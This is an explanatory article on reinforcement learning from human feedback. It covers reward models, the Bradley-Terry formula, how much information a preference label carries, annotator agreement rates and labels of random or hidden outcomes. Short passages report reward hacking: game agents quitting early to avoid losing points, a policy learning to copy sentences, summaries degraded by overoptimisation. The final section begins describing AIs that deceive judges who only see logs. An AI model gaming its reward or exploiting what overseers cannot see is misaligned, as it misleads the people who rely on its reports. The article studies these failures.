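# Diminishing returns of human feedback as a reward signal, and ways to need less of it

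## How does human feedback become a reward signal?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgements of their behaviour. A person compares two examples of behaviour, such as two answers from a chatbot or two clips of a simulated robot, and picks the better one. From many such choices, a second model learns to predict what people will prefer, and its predictions serve as the reward for training the first system. The method came out of work on robots and video games, and most people first saw its results in ChatGPT, OpenAI's 2022 chatbot. But human judgements take time and money to collect, and each additional one tends to improve the system less than the one before.

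### Policies, trajectories and rewards

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) illustrates this with a thermostat that has to hold a room at 70°F. At each moment it measures the temperature, turns the heater on or off, and receives a reward of 1 if the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The rule that turns a temperature into a heater setting is called the policy, and the sequence of temperatures and settings in one run is called a trajectory. Training looks for a policy whose trajectories collect as much reward as possible. The heater settings are random at first, and training makes the ones that led to more reward more likely. A language model can be trained the same way, with the prompt in place of the temperature and the answer in place of the heater settings, except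 that training usually treats the whole answer as one action with one reward.

The thermostat's reward can be written in one line, but the rewards for most tasks can't. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg, where it is hard to say what function of a robot's sensor readings to reward. A rough substitute can lead to reward hacking, where the policy scores well without doing the job. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) mentions agents that left a game early to avoid losing points. Text has the same problem. ROUGE, a common automatic score for summaries, measures overlap with a reference summary and tracks human opinion poorly. But people can often recognise a good summary or a clean table without being able to define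 one.

### Why nobody can score everything

The obvious remedy is to have a person give the reward directly, as some early systems did. In COACH, for example, a trainer rates the agent's actions as it goes, and the algorithm treats each rating as a measure of how much better the action was than the policy's usual ones. But Christiano and colleagues point out that such a system learns only while the trainer is giving feedback.

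Reinforcement learning needs far more practice than anyone can watch. When Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained a model to summarise posts from the website Reddit, a run took 1 million episodes, each of them one summary and one reward. At ten seconds per episode, scoring them all by hand would take

1,000,000 × 10 seconds = 10,000,000 seconds ≈ 2,778 hours,

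or about 69 forty-hour weeks for one person. Ten seconds is also generous for reading a post and judging a summary of it; at a minute each the total is nearly 17,000 hours. And that buys one training run. Changing a setting and starting again would need a fresh set of scores, because the new policy would write different summaries.

A reward model reduces the human effort needed because it learns from a sample of human judgements and then scores behaviour that nobody has looked at. Stiennon and colleagues released a dataset of 64,832 human comparisons, roughly one for every fifteen episodes of a run, and the same reward model can be used in many runs. Kaufmann and colleagues describe this as a form of semi-supervised learning, in which the labelled episodes train the reward model and the unlabelled ones still improve the policy.

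### The pipeline, step by step

For language models, the process starts with a policy that can already do the task passably, usually a pretrained model further trained on good examples. It then runs as follows.

**Sampling pairs.** The policy produces several responses to the same prompt. Stiennon and colleagues drew summaries from the current policy, its starting version and the people who wrote the posts.

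**Collecting preference labels.** A person picks the better of two responses, and their recorded choice is called a preference label. Researchers ask for comparisons because people find it hard to give consistent absolute scores. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) showed labellers four responses at a time, so that they compared more responses for each prompt they read.

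**Fitting the reward model.** The reward model gives each response a number, r. To connect these numbers with people's choices, nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

Equal rewards give a 50% chance. A gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 4 gives 98%. Only the gap matters, so adding the same constant to every reward changes nothing. Chess ratings work similarly, because the difference between two players' Elo ratings predicts who will win. For trajectories, r(A) is the sum of the rewards for every step in the clip.

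Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the average of the logistic loss

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

If the reward model already scores the chosen response 2 points higher than the other, the loss is about 0.13. If it scores that response 2 points lower, the loss is about 2.13, and the correction is larger. Lambert calls the formula a useful approximation, not a law of nature. It implies that people almost never prefer the lower-scored response when the gap is very large, but people sometimes press the wrong key. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, which caps the predicted preference at 95%.

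**Training the policy.** The policy now generates fresh responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (often one called PPO, proximal policy optimisation) makes high-scoring responses more likely. Left alone, this would push the policy towards text unlike anything the reward model saw in training, where its scores mean little. So the usual reward subtracts a penalty:

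R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)].

Here x is the prompt, y the response, π the policy in training and π₀ the starting policy. The average of the log ratio over the policy's own responses is the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from π₀, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving. Stiennon and colleagues used β = 0.05. With that value, a summary that has become 1,000 times likelier than it was under π₀ loses about 0.35 points, so the change is worthwhile only if the reward model scores the summary at least that much higher. The penalty also discourages the policy from collapsing onto a few stock answers.

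The penalty matters because the reward model is only a proxy for human judgement. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, an account of the same project, reports that the team varied the penalty and asked labellers to judge the results. Past a certain point, optimising harder against the reward model made the summaries worse, which is called overoptimisation. One overoptimised summary, of a post about taking up gymnastics at 28, ended in misspellings and swearing.

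### Collecting labels once or continually

In offline collection, people label responses from a fixed policy once, before the policy's training begins. In online collection, people keep labelling the policy's newest behaviour during training, and the reward model trains again on the larger set of labels. Offline collection is simpler to run, but the policy changes as it learns, so the labels cover only its earlier behaviour.

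How much this matters depends on the task. Ziegler and colleagues found that labellers preferred the online policy 71% of the time on Reddit summaries. On two simpler tasks, continuing a story in a positive tone or with vivid description, the two approaches showed no real difference, perhaps because those tasks needed so little data and the policy needed to change less. In the video game Pong, Christiano and colleagues found that an agent whose reward model was trained only on early labels sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless identical rallies.

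Online collection also has a practical drawback, since labellers have to keep pace with the training run. Stiennon and colleagues returned to collecting labels in large batches, retraining between batches on everything collected so far. They did this, and supervised labellers more closely, to improve label quality.

### The 2017 experiments

The modern form of the method goes back to Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind. They took eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games, hid the true reward from the agent, and had contractors compare clips one to two seconds long. They used 700 human labels for each robotics task and 5,500 for each Atari game. Each comparison typically took three to five seconds, so labeling took between half an hour and five hours per task or game.

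The agents practised for far longer. An Atari run lasted 50 million timesteps, or about 926 hours of play at 15 timesteps per second. Each of the 5,500 comparisons covered two 25-timestep clips, so together they covered at most 275,000 timesteps, or 0.55% of the agent's experience. This is consistent with the paper's figure of less than 1%.

On the robotics tasks, training with 700 labels nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. Atari was harder, though the agents learned substantially on most games. The team also trained agents on tasks that had no existing reward. For example, a one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons, collected in less than an hour.

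To measure the effect of human error, they replaced the contractors with a program that always chose the clip with the higher true reward. On the robotics tasks, human labels ranged from half as efficient as these synthetic labels to equally efficient. On most Atari games, human labels worked as well as the same number of synthetic ones or slightly worse, and often matched a run with 40% fewer synthetic labels. Human labels worked better in two cases. Contractors judging a four-legged robot were told to prefer it upright, and those judging a driving game tended to reward any progress towards passing another car, which gave the agent something to learn from before it could pass one. The exact ratios deserve little weight, because each human result comes from a single run while the synthetic results average several. A two-second clip also usually shows what matters in these tasks. In Qbert,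 where short clips can be confusing, the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level.

Christiano and colleagues estimated that their method reduced the human interaction needed by roughly three orders of magnitude overall. The reward model was therefore the first way to reduce the number of labels needed, and most later ones build on it. They also estimated that an Atari run required about $36 of labour and $25 of computing, and wrote that they were "already hitting diminishing returns", meaning that a further cut in labels would save little when computing cost nearly as much. This applied to non-experts paid the US minimum wage to answer questions that took a few seconds.

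### Two kinds of uncertainty and two kinds of error

When a reward model gives two answers the same score, it predicts a 50% chance that a person will prefer either one. Its training data may contain nothing like them, in which case a few labels could settle the matter. This is called epistemic uncertainty. Or people may be evenly divided, in which case no number of labels will make the next person's choice predictable. This is called aleatoric, or irreducible, uncertainty. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) contrasts a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili might give even odds on both, but a dictionary would settle the meaning of the word and not the result of the toss.

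An ordinary reward model outputs a single number, which doesn't distinguish the model's own uncertainty from the irreducible uncertainty in human judgements. *RewardUQ* (2026) covers reward models that also output upper and lower bounds, which should be further apart where training data was sparse. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) measures the model's uncertainty by how much several estimators disagree, and irreducible uncertainty by how much several people disagree about the same behaviour.

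Disagreement between people is an imperfect measure of irreducible noise, because how much noise is irreducible depends on what the learner can observe. If half the labellers like detailed answers and half like short ones, their labels look random unless the data include who gave each one. The standard Bradley-Terry setup assumes that everyone shares the same preferences. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review with the same title as Lambert's book, describes models that use information about the labeller.

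Label noise, one of two kinds of error in the labels, is random. A labeller gets tired, misreads a line or guesses, and because these mistakes fall in both directions, more labels average them out. Stiennon and colleagues measured this effect using the agreement rate, the share of comparisons on which two judges make the same choice. Single labellers agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and the majority vote of three labellers agreed 77% of the time. Three votes would have reached 81% if the researchers had always been right and the labellers' mistakes had been independent. But the researchers agreed with one another only 73% of the time, and some comparisons were hard for everybody.

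Systematic errors in human labels favour the same kind of answer each time. Ziegler and colleagues told their labellers to penalise inaccurate summaries but not copied ones, and some apparently checked for copying as a quick test of accuracy. The policy learned to copy whole sentences, and the labellers liked the results. The 60,000 labels did not correct this habit because they probably caused it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 textbook, lists a preference for longer answers and for fluent but wrong ones among the common errors in preference data.

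*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) gives an example in which a bias caused by raters' condition while judging moves the preference between two equally good answers from 50% to 53%. With 100 labels on that pair, the random error is about five percentage points, which hides the shift. With 10,000 labels, it falls to half a point and the estimate settles near 53%, which the Bradley-Terry formula turns into a reward gap of 0.12. It is less clear how often real datasets contain errors of this kind. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports inconsistencies that follow the framing of the prompt and so do not appear random, but it also presents the opposing view that they are too rare to affect the trained models much.

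## How much does one human comparison tell the learner?

A preference label can carry at most one bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Human labels carry less because judges make mistakes. How much less depends on how often they err, which researchers can estimate from how often two judges agree.

### Bits per label

Suppose that one of two answers is better and the learner has no idea which, so it starts with one bit of uncertainty. A judge picks the better answer with probability 1 − e and the worse one with probability e. A learner that goes by the label will then be wrong with probability e. The uncertainty that remains is the binary entropy of e,

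H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e),

so the label carries 1 − H(e) bits. A judge who never errs supplies the whole bit, and one who errs half the time supplies nothing. The value falls quickly, since an error rate of 10% leaves only 0.53 bits.

To measure e directly, somebody would have to know the right answers. Agreement offers a way round this. If two judges err independently and at the same rate, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

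a = (1 − e)² + e², and therefore (1 − 2e)² = 2a − 1.

For the 73% agreement among Stiennon and colleagues' researchers, 2a − 1 = 0.46, so the error rate is about 0.16 and each label carries about 0.36 bits. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, measured about 63% agreement between researchers at the AI company Anthropic and crowdworkers on comparisons of chatbot answers. That gives an error rate of about 0.25 and about 0.20 bits per label, so lowering agreement by ten points removes almost half the information.

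Errors also raise the number of labels needed for a close pair. If 55% of careful judgements would favour answer A, its margin over an even split is five points. Random errors at rate e multiply that margin by 1 − 2e. Because sampling error falls only with the square root of the number of labels, detecting the smaller margin takes 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels, or 1/(2a − 1) in terms of the agreement rate a. About 400 careful judgements would put the margin two standard errors above zero. Reaching the same threshold takes about 870 labels (2.2 times as many) at 73% agreement and about 1,540 (3.8 times as many) at 63%.

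Many papers report agreement as kappa, which corrects for the agreement that guessing would produce. When both answers are equally common, guessers agree half the time, so kappa is (a − 0.5)/0.5, where a is the raw agreement rate. This is again 2a − 1. With a kappa of 0.4 on two-way choices, a close pair therefore needs about 2.5 times as many labels as it would with perfect agreement.

### Where real judges break the assumptions

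The first assumption, that the learner starts from even odds, seldom holds. If the learner already gives one answer a 90% chance of being better, a label with a 16% error rate provides 0.14 bits of information instead of 0.36.

Judges also differ in skill. With two error rates, the formula becomes 2a − 1 = (1 − 2e₁)(1 − 2e₂), and the agreement rate alone doesn't determine either one. Bai and colleagues compared researchers with crowdworkers and found 63% agreement. If the researchers erred 10% of the time, the crowdworkers erred about 34% of the time, and a crowdworker's label carried 0.08 bits.

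Some pairs are also harder to judge than others. If 46% of pairs were obvious to everyone and people guessed on the rest, two judges would still agree 73% of the time. A learner that could identify the obvious pairs would get 0.46 bits from an average label, while one that couldn't would get only 0.16.

Shared errors distort the formula's result most because they raise agreement. Two judges who always choose the longer answer agree every time, so the formula gives a full bit. In *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues list other habits known from survey research, such as favouring whichever option came last or pressing the same button throughout. They knew of no study that had measured fatigue or these habits in RLHF. Judges' standards can also drift over time, so *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends calibration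 tasks and periodic audits. Stiennon and colleagues checked for drift by including comparisons between a model's summary and a human-written one in most batches, and found that the share of labellers preferring each stayed roughly constant.

### Why close pairs teach a lot and produce inconsistent labels

Bits about which answer is better are only part of what a reward model needs. Policy training weighs reward against the KL penalty, so the size of the gap between two answers matters as well. The Bradley-Terry model with a noise scale β (a different quantity from the penalty strength β) gives the chance of choosing A as p = σ(Δ/β), where Δ is the reward gap. The Fisher information of one label about Δ is

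I(Δ) = p(1 − p)/β²,

which peaks at 1/(4β²) when the gap is zero. Fisher information measures how sharply the label probabilities respond to a change in the gap. With n labels on a pair, the standard error of the estimated gap is about 1/√(n × I). Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, derives the same maximum, using the inverse of the noise scale.

The table sets β to 1. Its fourth column assumes that the learner knows the size of the gap but not its direction.

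| Reward gap | Chance of the likelier choice | Chance that two labels agree | Bits about which is better | Fisher information about the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 73% | 61% | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 88% | 79% | 0.47 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 98% | 96% | 0.87 | 0.02 |

People label close pairs least consistently, but each of those labels provides the most information about the size of the gap. Moving the gap from 0 to 2 changes the expected share of votes from 50% to 88%, a difference that a dozen or so labels would usually reveal. Moving it from 3 to 5 changes the share from 95% to 99%, which a dozen labels would almost never reveal. A few labels on a lopsided pair are enough to show which option people prefer, but they provide little information about the size of the gap.

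Learning which answer in a close pair is better still takes many labels. Xing's lower bound implies that a learner needs at least 325 labels to pick the better answer 95% of the time when the gap is 0.1, compared with at least four when the gap is 1. A mistake about a gap of 0.1 does little harm, though, because the two answers are almost equally good.

Theoretical work on choosing comparisons reaches a similar conclusion. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) advises comparing answers fairly close in reward, because estimates of the gap become unstable as the choice probability nears 0 or 1. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) adds that the two answers should differ widely in their features. A comparison between near-copies has an uncertain outcome but gives the reward model little information about anything else.

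The analysis so far assumes that the judge's noise, β, is fixed. Doubling β cuts the Fisher information to a quarter. A 50–50 split also doesn't show whether the answers are equally good or the judges couldn't tell them apart, cases Xing calls "hard because close" and "hard because hidden". If judges pay no attention to the relevant difference, their labels are as unpredictable as fair coin tosses and give the learner no information.

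The information that a label is expected to supply is therefore the learner's uncertainty about what the judge will choose, minus the uncertainty that would remain if the learner knew the true gap. Take three pairs:

- The learner thinks a gap of +4 and a gap of −4 equally likely. It can't predict the label, but the judge will almost certainly choose correctly, so the label carries 0.87 bits.
- The learner knows that the gap is zero. It can't predict the label here either, but the label carries nothing.
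- The learner knows that the gap is +4. It can predict the label, which again carries nothing.

A label is worth most where the learner is unsure and the judge is not.

Collecting more labels doesn't correct for uneven attention. Xing gives an example in which three answers, A, B and C, have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. Judges easily notice the difference between B and C but barely notice the other two differences, so 60% prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and 88% prefer B to C. The majority is right about every pair, but a Bradley-Terry model fitted to these votes ranks B above A because B's large win over C raises its score so much.

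Xing looked for such patterns in 15,001 decisive votes between 32 language models on Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare chatbots. No single set of scores could represent 4.2% of the overall pattern, compared with 2.5% expected from sampling noise. The effect was detectable but small, a loss of about 0.003 bits per comparison. Uneven attention may not be the cause, since pooling different prompts and voters can produce the same pattern.

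### Human and synthetic labels in control tasks

In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) tested whether the pairs with the most agreement train the best policies, as they would if agreement measured the value of labels. They used a simulated figure learning to stand, walk and run. Fifty people judged each pair of clips, and the majority choice became the label. For comparison, a program produced synthetic labels from the true reward, as in the 2017 experiments.

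In the first round, the crowd and the program judged the same clips. Their labels matched on 71% of pairs for standing, 75% for walking and 58% for running. Some of the mismatch came from ties, since the crowd often called a pair equal and the program never did. The crowd's labels still produced better policies at this stage. On a scale where 1 is the return of a policy trained on the true reward, the crowd's policies scored 0.66 against the program's 0.54 for standing, 0.87 against 0.69 for walking, and 1.01 against 0.96 for running.

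After the last round of labels the order reversed, with the synthetic labels ahead by 0.96 to 0.61 on standing and by smaller margins on the other tasks. This happened even though agreement within the crowd had risen during training, from a kappa of about 0.1 to 0.45. Metcalf and colleagues suggest that people struggle to guide a policy once its behaviour is close to the target. The test also favours the synthetic labels, because the reward function that produced them also graded the final policies. People may have had a different target in mind, since the policy they trained to walk actually ran.

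Metcalf and colleagues then trained policies on 100 first-round pairs chosen in three ways:

| Pairs used for training | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most agreement | 0.55 | 0.56 | 1.08 |
| Random | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| Least agreement | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.87 |

Random pairs worked better than the pairs people agreed on most in two tasks and nearly as well in the third, while the pairs people agreed on least did worst in all three. This fits the account above, in which the learner gains little from pairs that are obvious or on which people are guessing. Stiennon and colleagues similarly found that, for summaries, labels people gave with low confidence helped the reward model less than confident ones, but including them was still better than leaving them out.

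### How often people agree

Stiennon and colleagues' 73% was an average. Agreement ranged from about 65%, when the weakest labellers compared two summaries by the same policy, to about 85%, when the strongest labellers compared a model's summary with a human one. When the researchers discussed comparisons, they agreed about 95% of the time. Discussion may have revealed details that one of them had missed, though it also gives people a chance to persuade each other.

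Bai and colleagues described their 63% agreement as poor compared with the figures for Stiennon and colleagues and for InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, presented in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They had let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" meant, and had selected them for the quality of their conversations, not for agreement.

Later studies cover a wider range of material. *HREF* (2024), a test of how well models follow instructions, had 16 people with degrees who had passed a qualification test judge pairs of answers. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) had three experts judge each of 5,651 pairs of long research reports. In *SocialArena* (2026), a test of social intelligence in language models, three annotators chose among four answers. *Distill, Debate, Discover*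 (2026) used annotators to compare the output of systems that generate research ideas, and allowed ties. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked ten people to judge the same chatbot answers again three days later.

| Study | Whose choices | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Researchers with one another | 73% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Labellers with one another | 72% |
| Bai and colleagues | Researchers with crowdworkers | About 63% |
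| *HREF* | Each annotator with the others | 59.5% to 74.3%, by type of instruction |
| *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* | Experts with one another | 71.4% |
| *SocialArena* | All three annotators, four options | 39.2% |
| *Distill, Debate, Discover* | Annotators with one another, ties allowed | 44.0% |
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | The same person after three days | 68.0% |

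The two lowest figures understate how much annotators agreed. In *SocialArena*, three people guessing among four options would all agree only 6.25% of the time, and the results imply that any two annotators agreed on about 57% of items. In *Distill, Debate, Discover*, annotators directly contradicted each other in only 10% of cases. In most of their disagreements, one person declared a tie and the other picked a winner, so it is hard to interpret an agreement rate without knowing how ties were treated.

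The information in each label also varies with subject matter. The experts judging research reports reached a kappa of 0.50 on law and regulation but only 0.35 on the arts, which the formula converts to 0.40 and 0.27 bits per label. The same paper treats the experts' 71.4% agreement as a practical upper bound for a model trained on their labels, but the true ceiling is probably higher. Two experts disagree when exactly one of them errs, while a model that always picked the better report would disagree with an expert only when that expert erred. That happens about 17% of the time, so the model would match 83% of labels. If some pairs are obvious and others are toss-ups, the ceiling is lower than 83% but still at least 71.4%.

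Much higher figures usually come from filtered data. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a kappa of 0.890 for more than 40,000 comparisons, many of them by specialists in science, programming or particular languages. Three to five people rated how strongly they preferred one response in each pair. The team kept the three closest judgements and dropped pairs on which even those three were far apart. They also used a weighted kappa, which penalises small disagreements only lightly. The result therefore measures the consistency of the labels that were kept, not how often two annotators first agreed. On two datasets without this filtering, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) calculated weighted kappas of 0.268 and 0.389 in *Diverging Preferences*.

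Another response is to avoid the problem, as *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) mostly does. Citing the subjectivity of pairwise preferences, this widely used test scores reward models mainly on picking the one correct answer out of four. It also includes questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. On these, a reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one without strongly favouring red over green.

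### Is disagreement noise or a difference in values?

The formula for bits per label assumes that one answer is better and that anyone who chose the other made a mistake. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) makes the same assumption. It estimates that the share of wrong labels in public preference datasets varies widely and comes close to 50% in the worst case. Its aim is to stop reward models from memorising the wrong labels. If the assumption holds, averaging labels is the right remedy.

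Averaging several labels on one pair still yields less information than labeling different pairs, because the second and third votes partly repeat the first. With a 16% error rate, three labels on one pair carry about 0.71 bits in total, while three labels on three different pairs carry 1.09. Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one label per comparison so that they could get through more comparisons.

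Findings by Zhang and colleagues suggest that when an annotator disagrees with the others, the label often accurately records what that person wants. They looked at two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of answers. Annotators preferred opposite answers, at least one of them strongly, on 39% of pairs in the first dataset and 24% in the second. After reading samples of these pairs, the researchers judged that more than 75% of the disagreements involved matters such as length, format or an ambiguous request. Outright errors in the answers played a part in 14% of the disagreements in the first dataset and 24% in the second.

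On this view, a majority vote discards information about how much people disagree. If 60% of people want the short answer and 40% the long one, the majority label is the same as if everyone had wanted the short one. Training on every individual label keeps the 60%, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.41. But the short answer still gets the higher score, so a policy that maximises reward will give it to everybody. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models scored contested pairs much like uncontested ones, even when trained on all the individual labels.

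They therefore trained reward models to predict a spread of scores instead of one number. These models were better at distinguishing pairs people disagreed on from pairs they agreed on. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) likewise keeps the share of votes for each answer and compares models that predict both an average and a variance. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) treats aggregating judgments as a choice about whose valid interpretation the system learns.

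Several papers take a middle position on disagreement. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) treats it as noise when it comes from inattention or unclear instructions, and as signal when the task requires people to draw on their own beliefs. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) separates random variation from systematic variation, which a model can learn. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) removes logically inconsistent labels and models the remaining disagreement. But in its example, two people prefer the same answer and differ only about how bad the other one is, which is an easier case than when they prefer different answers.

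One vote per person can't show whether people disagree because their tastes differ or because they are unsure. Suppose the votes on a short answer and a long one split 60–40. If the split comes from two groups with firm and opposite tastes, two people chosen at random will agree 52% of the time. They will also agree 52% of the time if everyone is unsure and chooses the short answer with a probability of 60%. Asking the same person twice distinguishes the two cases, because people with firm tastes will always repeat their choice, while unsure people will do so only 52% of the time.

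The little evidence on whether people repeat their own choices suggests that they are often unsure. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports that people preferred the same answer again 73.9% of the time when they had first called it much better, and 58.6% of the time when they had called it slightly better. Those rates cover only 75 comparisons, and a change from a preference to a tie counts as a failure to repeat. Still, the overall repeat rate of 68% is no higher than many agreement rates between different people, so stable differences in taste can't explain all of the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues worked out the causes of disagreement by reading the answers, which doesn't show whether the annotators would have made the same choices again.

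*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* argues that some labels are neither mistakes nor expressions of the annotator's values, because the annotator had no preference until asked. One annotator rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. Averaging would help if such answers were random, but in a dataset of harm ratings, less consistent annotators rated content as less harmful. Removing them changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts. These data are ratings, not comparisons, and nobody has shown that removing these annotators produces a better reward model. Repeating questions also wouldn't reveal that annotators interpret "helpful" differently from one another if each answers consistently.

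Lambert's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* still lists as an open question whether disagreement between annotators is noise or signal. The cheapest way to make progress is probably to ask the same annotators a small share of the questions again and record who gave each answer. If a disagreement disappears when they answer again, the question needs more votes or clearer instructions. If it persists, the reward model should take into account whose preference it is predicting.

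## Why are judgements less informative when outcomes are random, hidden or delayed?

A judge comparing two short summaries can see all the evidence, but in many other tasks some of it is missing. A plan can succeed through luck, a software agent can do most of its work out of sight, advice can take months to show its effects, and a program can be too long to check in the time available. People will still give a preference label in these cases, but they base it partly on chance or a guess. Depending on the task, this adds noise, systematic error or both to the labels.

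### Random outcomes

Suppose plan A succeeds with probability 0.6 and plan B with probability 0.5. A judge watches one attempt at each and prefers whichever succeeded. Only A succeeds in 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of cases, and only B succeeds in 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%. In the remaining half, both plans succeed or both fail, and the judge picks at random. The label therefore favours A with probability

0.30 + 0.50/2 = 0.55.

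The judge has misread nothing, yet each label carries only about 0.007 bits about which plan is better, compared with 0.36 bits for the labels of Stiennon and colleagues' researchers. For a 95% chance that the majority favours A, the margin of five points has to equal 1.645 standard errors:

n ≈ (1.645 × √(0.55 × 0.45) / 0.05)² ≈ 268,

or about 270 labels.

The randomness in this example is pure noise, and there are ways to reduce it that need fewer than 270 labels. If judges can declare a tie instead of tossing a coin, about 130 comparisons are enough. If they see ten attempts at each plan instead of one, a label favours A about 67% of the time, and about 20 labels are enough. This requires about 200 attempts at each plan, which makes sense in a simulator, where attempts cost less than people's time.

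Luck causes systematic error when the possible gains and losses differ in size. For example, a gamble that gains 1 point nine times out of ten and otherwise loses 20 is worse than doing nothing, because it loses 1.1 points on average. But a judge who sees one attempt will prefer the gamble 90% of the time. A Bradley-Terry model that scores plans would therefore give the gamble a score 2.2 higher than doing nothing, no matter how many labels it was trained on. A reward model that scores outcomes can avoid this error, because policy training then averages over many attempts. But it has to learn how much worse the loss is than the gain, and choices between outcomes provide little evidence about that.

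Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) give a proof of this difficulty in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. In their example, a safe action earns 0, while a risky one earns either −10 or a prize, with equal probability. The risky action is better on average if the prize is 11 and worse if it is 9. A judge who compares only the results and never errs prefers the prize to safety and safety to the loss in both cases. The labels are identical, so no number of them reveals which action is better. A judge who errs as the Bradley-Terry model predicts would choose safety over the prize about once in 60,000 comparisons if the prize is 11 and once in 8,100 if it is 9. Enough labels would reveal this difference, but nobody collects that many on one pair.

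Knox and colleagues propose that people judge decisions instead of results. The usual model assumes that a person compares the summed reward in each clip. Theirs assumes that the person compares regret, which measures how far each action fell short of the best one available:

regret = Σ [V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a)].

V\*(s) is the total reward an agent can expect from situation s if it acts as well as possible from then on, and Q\*(s, a) is what it can expect if it takes action a first. The best action has zero regret whether or not it pays off, so a judge who follows this model gives no credit for a lucky outcome. With a prize of 11, the risky action has zero regret even when it loses, and the safe action has a regret of 0.5. With a prize of 9, the risky action has a regret of 0.5 and the safe action has zero. The labels now change exactly where the best policy changes, and Knox and colleagues prove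 that unlimited labels of this kind always determine the best policies.

To test how people actually choose, workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk were taught a delivery game. A van on a 10 × 10 grid earned 50 for reaching its destination, lost 50 for hitting a sheep, and lost a small amount for each move. After people who had misunderstood the game were removed, 1,812 preferences from 50 people remained. The average logistic loss in predicting these choices was 0.62 using summed reward and 0.57 using regret, compared with 0.69 for guessing. Summed reward therefore accounted for about 0.11 bits per label and regret for about 0.18, out of a possible 1 bit, so neither model explains most of what people chose.

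The difference mattered mainly when labels were scarce. With roughly 20 to 90 training labels, the regret model led to a near-optimal policy more often than the summed-reward model did. With about 180 or more, both models always led to one. However, the team had collected some of the data specifically to help the summed-reward model, which performed worse than random behaviour without that data.

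These data show that people care about where a clip starts and ends as well as what it earns. They can't show whether people disregard luck, because the van always moved where the player steered it. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either the decision or the result, depending on how they are asked. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tested this in a game with random moves. When the question was "Which path reflects better decision-making?", people's answers fitted the regret model better than a control group's did.

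Asking people to judge the decision instead of the outcome takes little effort and recovers some of the information lost to luck. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) warns that outcomes measure the quality of decisions only under strong assumptions, such as that the decision maker had enough information to learn the true probabilities. But judging a decision requires knowing what a good one would have been, which is harder for a judge with less expertise. The training method also has to match the question. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) points out that many systems assume human labels reflect summed reward, when regret describes those labels better. The reward they learn is then closer to an advantage, the negative of regret.

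### Hidden information

A user who asks a software agent to install a program usually sees a log of the work, not the work itself. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse what RLHF learns from such a judge. Let s be the true sequence of events, G(s) its true value, and o what the judge observes. After seeing o, the judge assigns each possible sequence a probability B(s | o), and values the observation at

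G_obs(o) = Σ B(s | o) × G(s).

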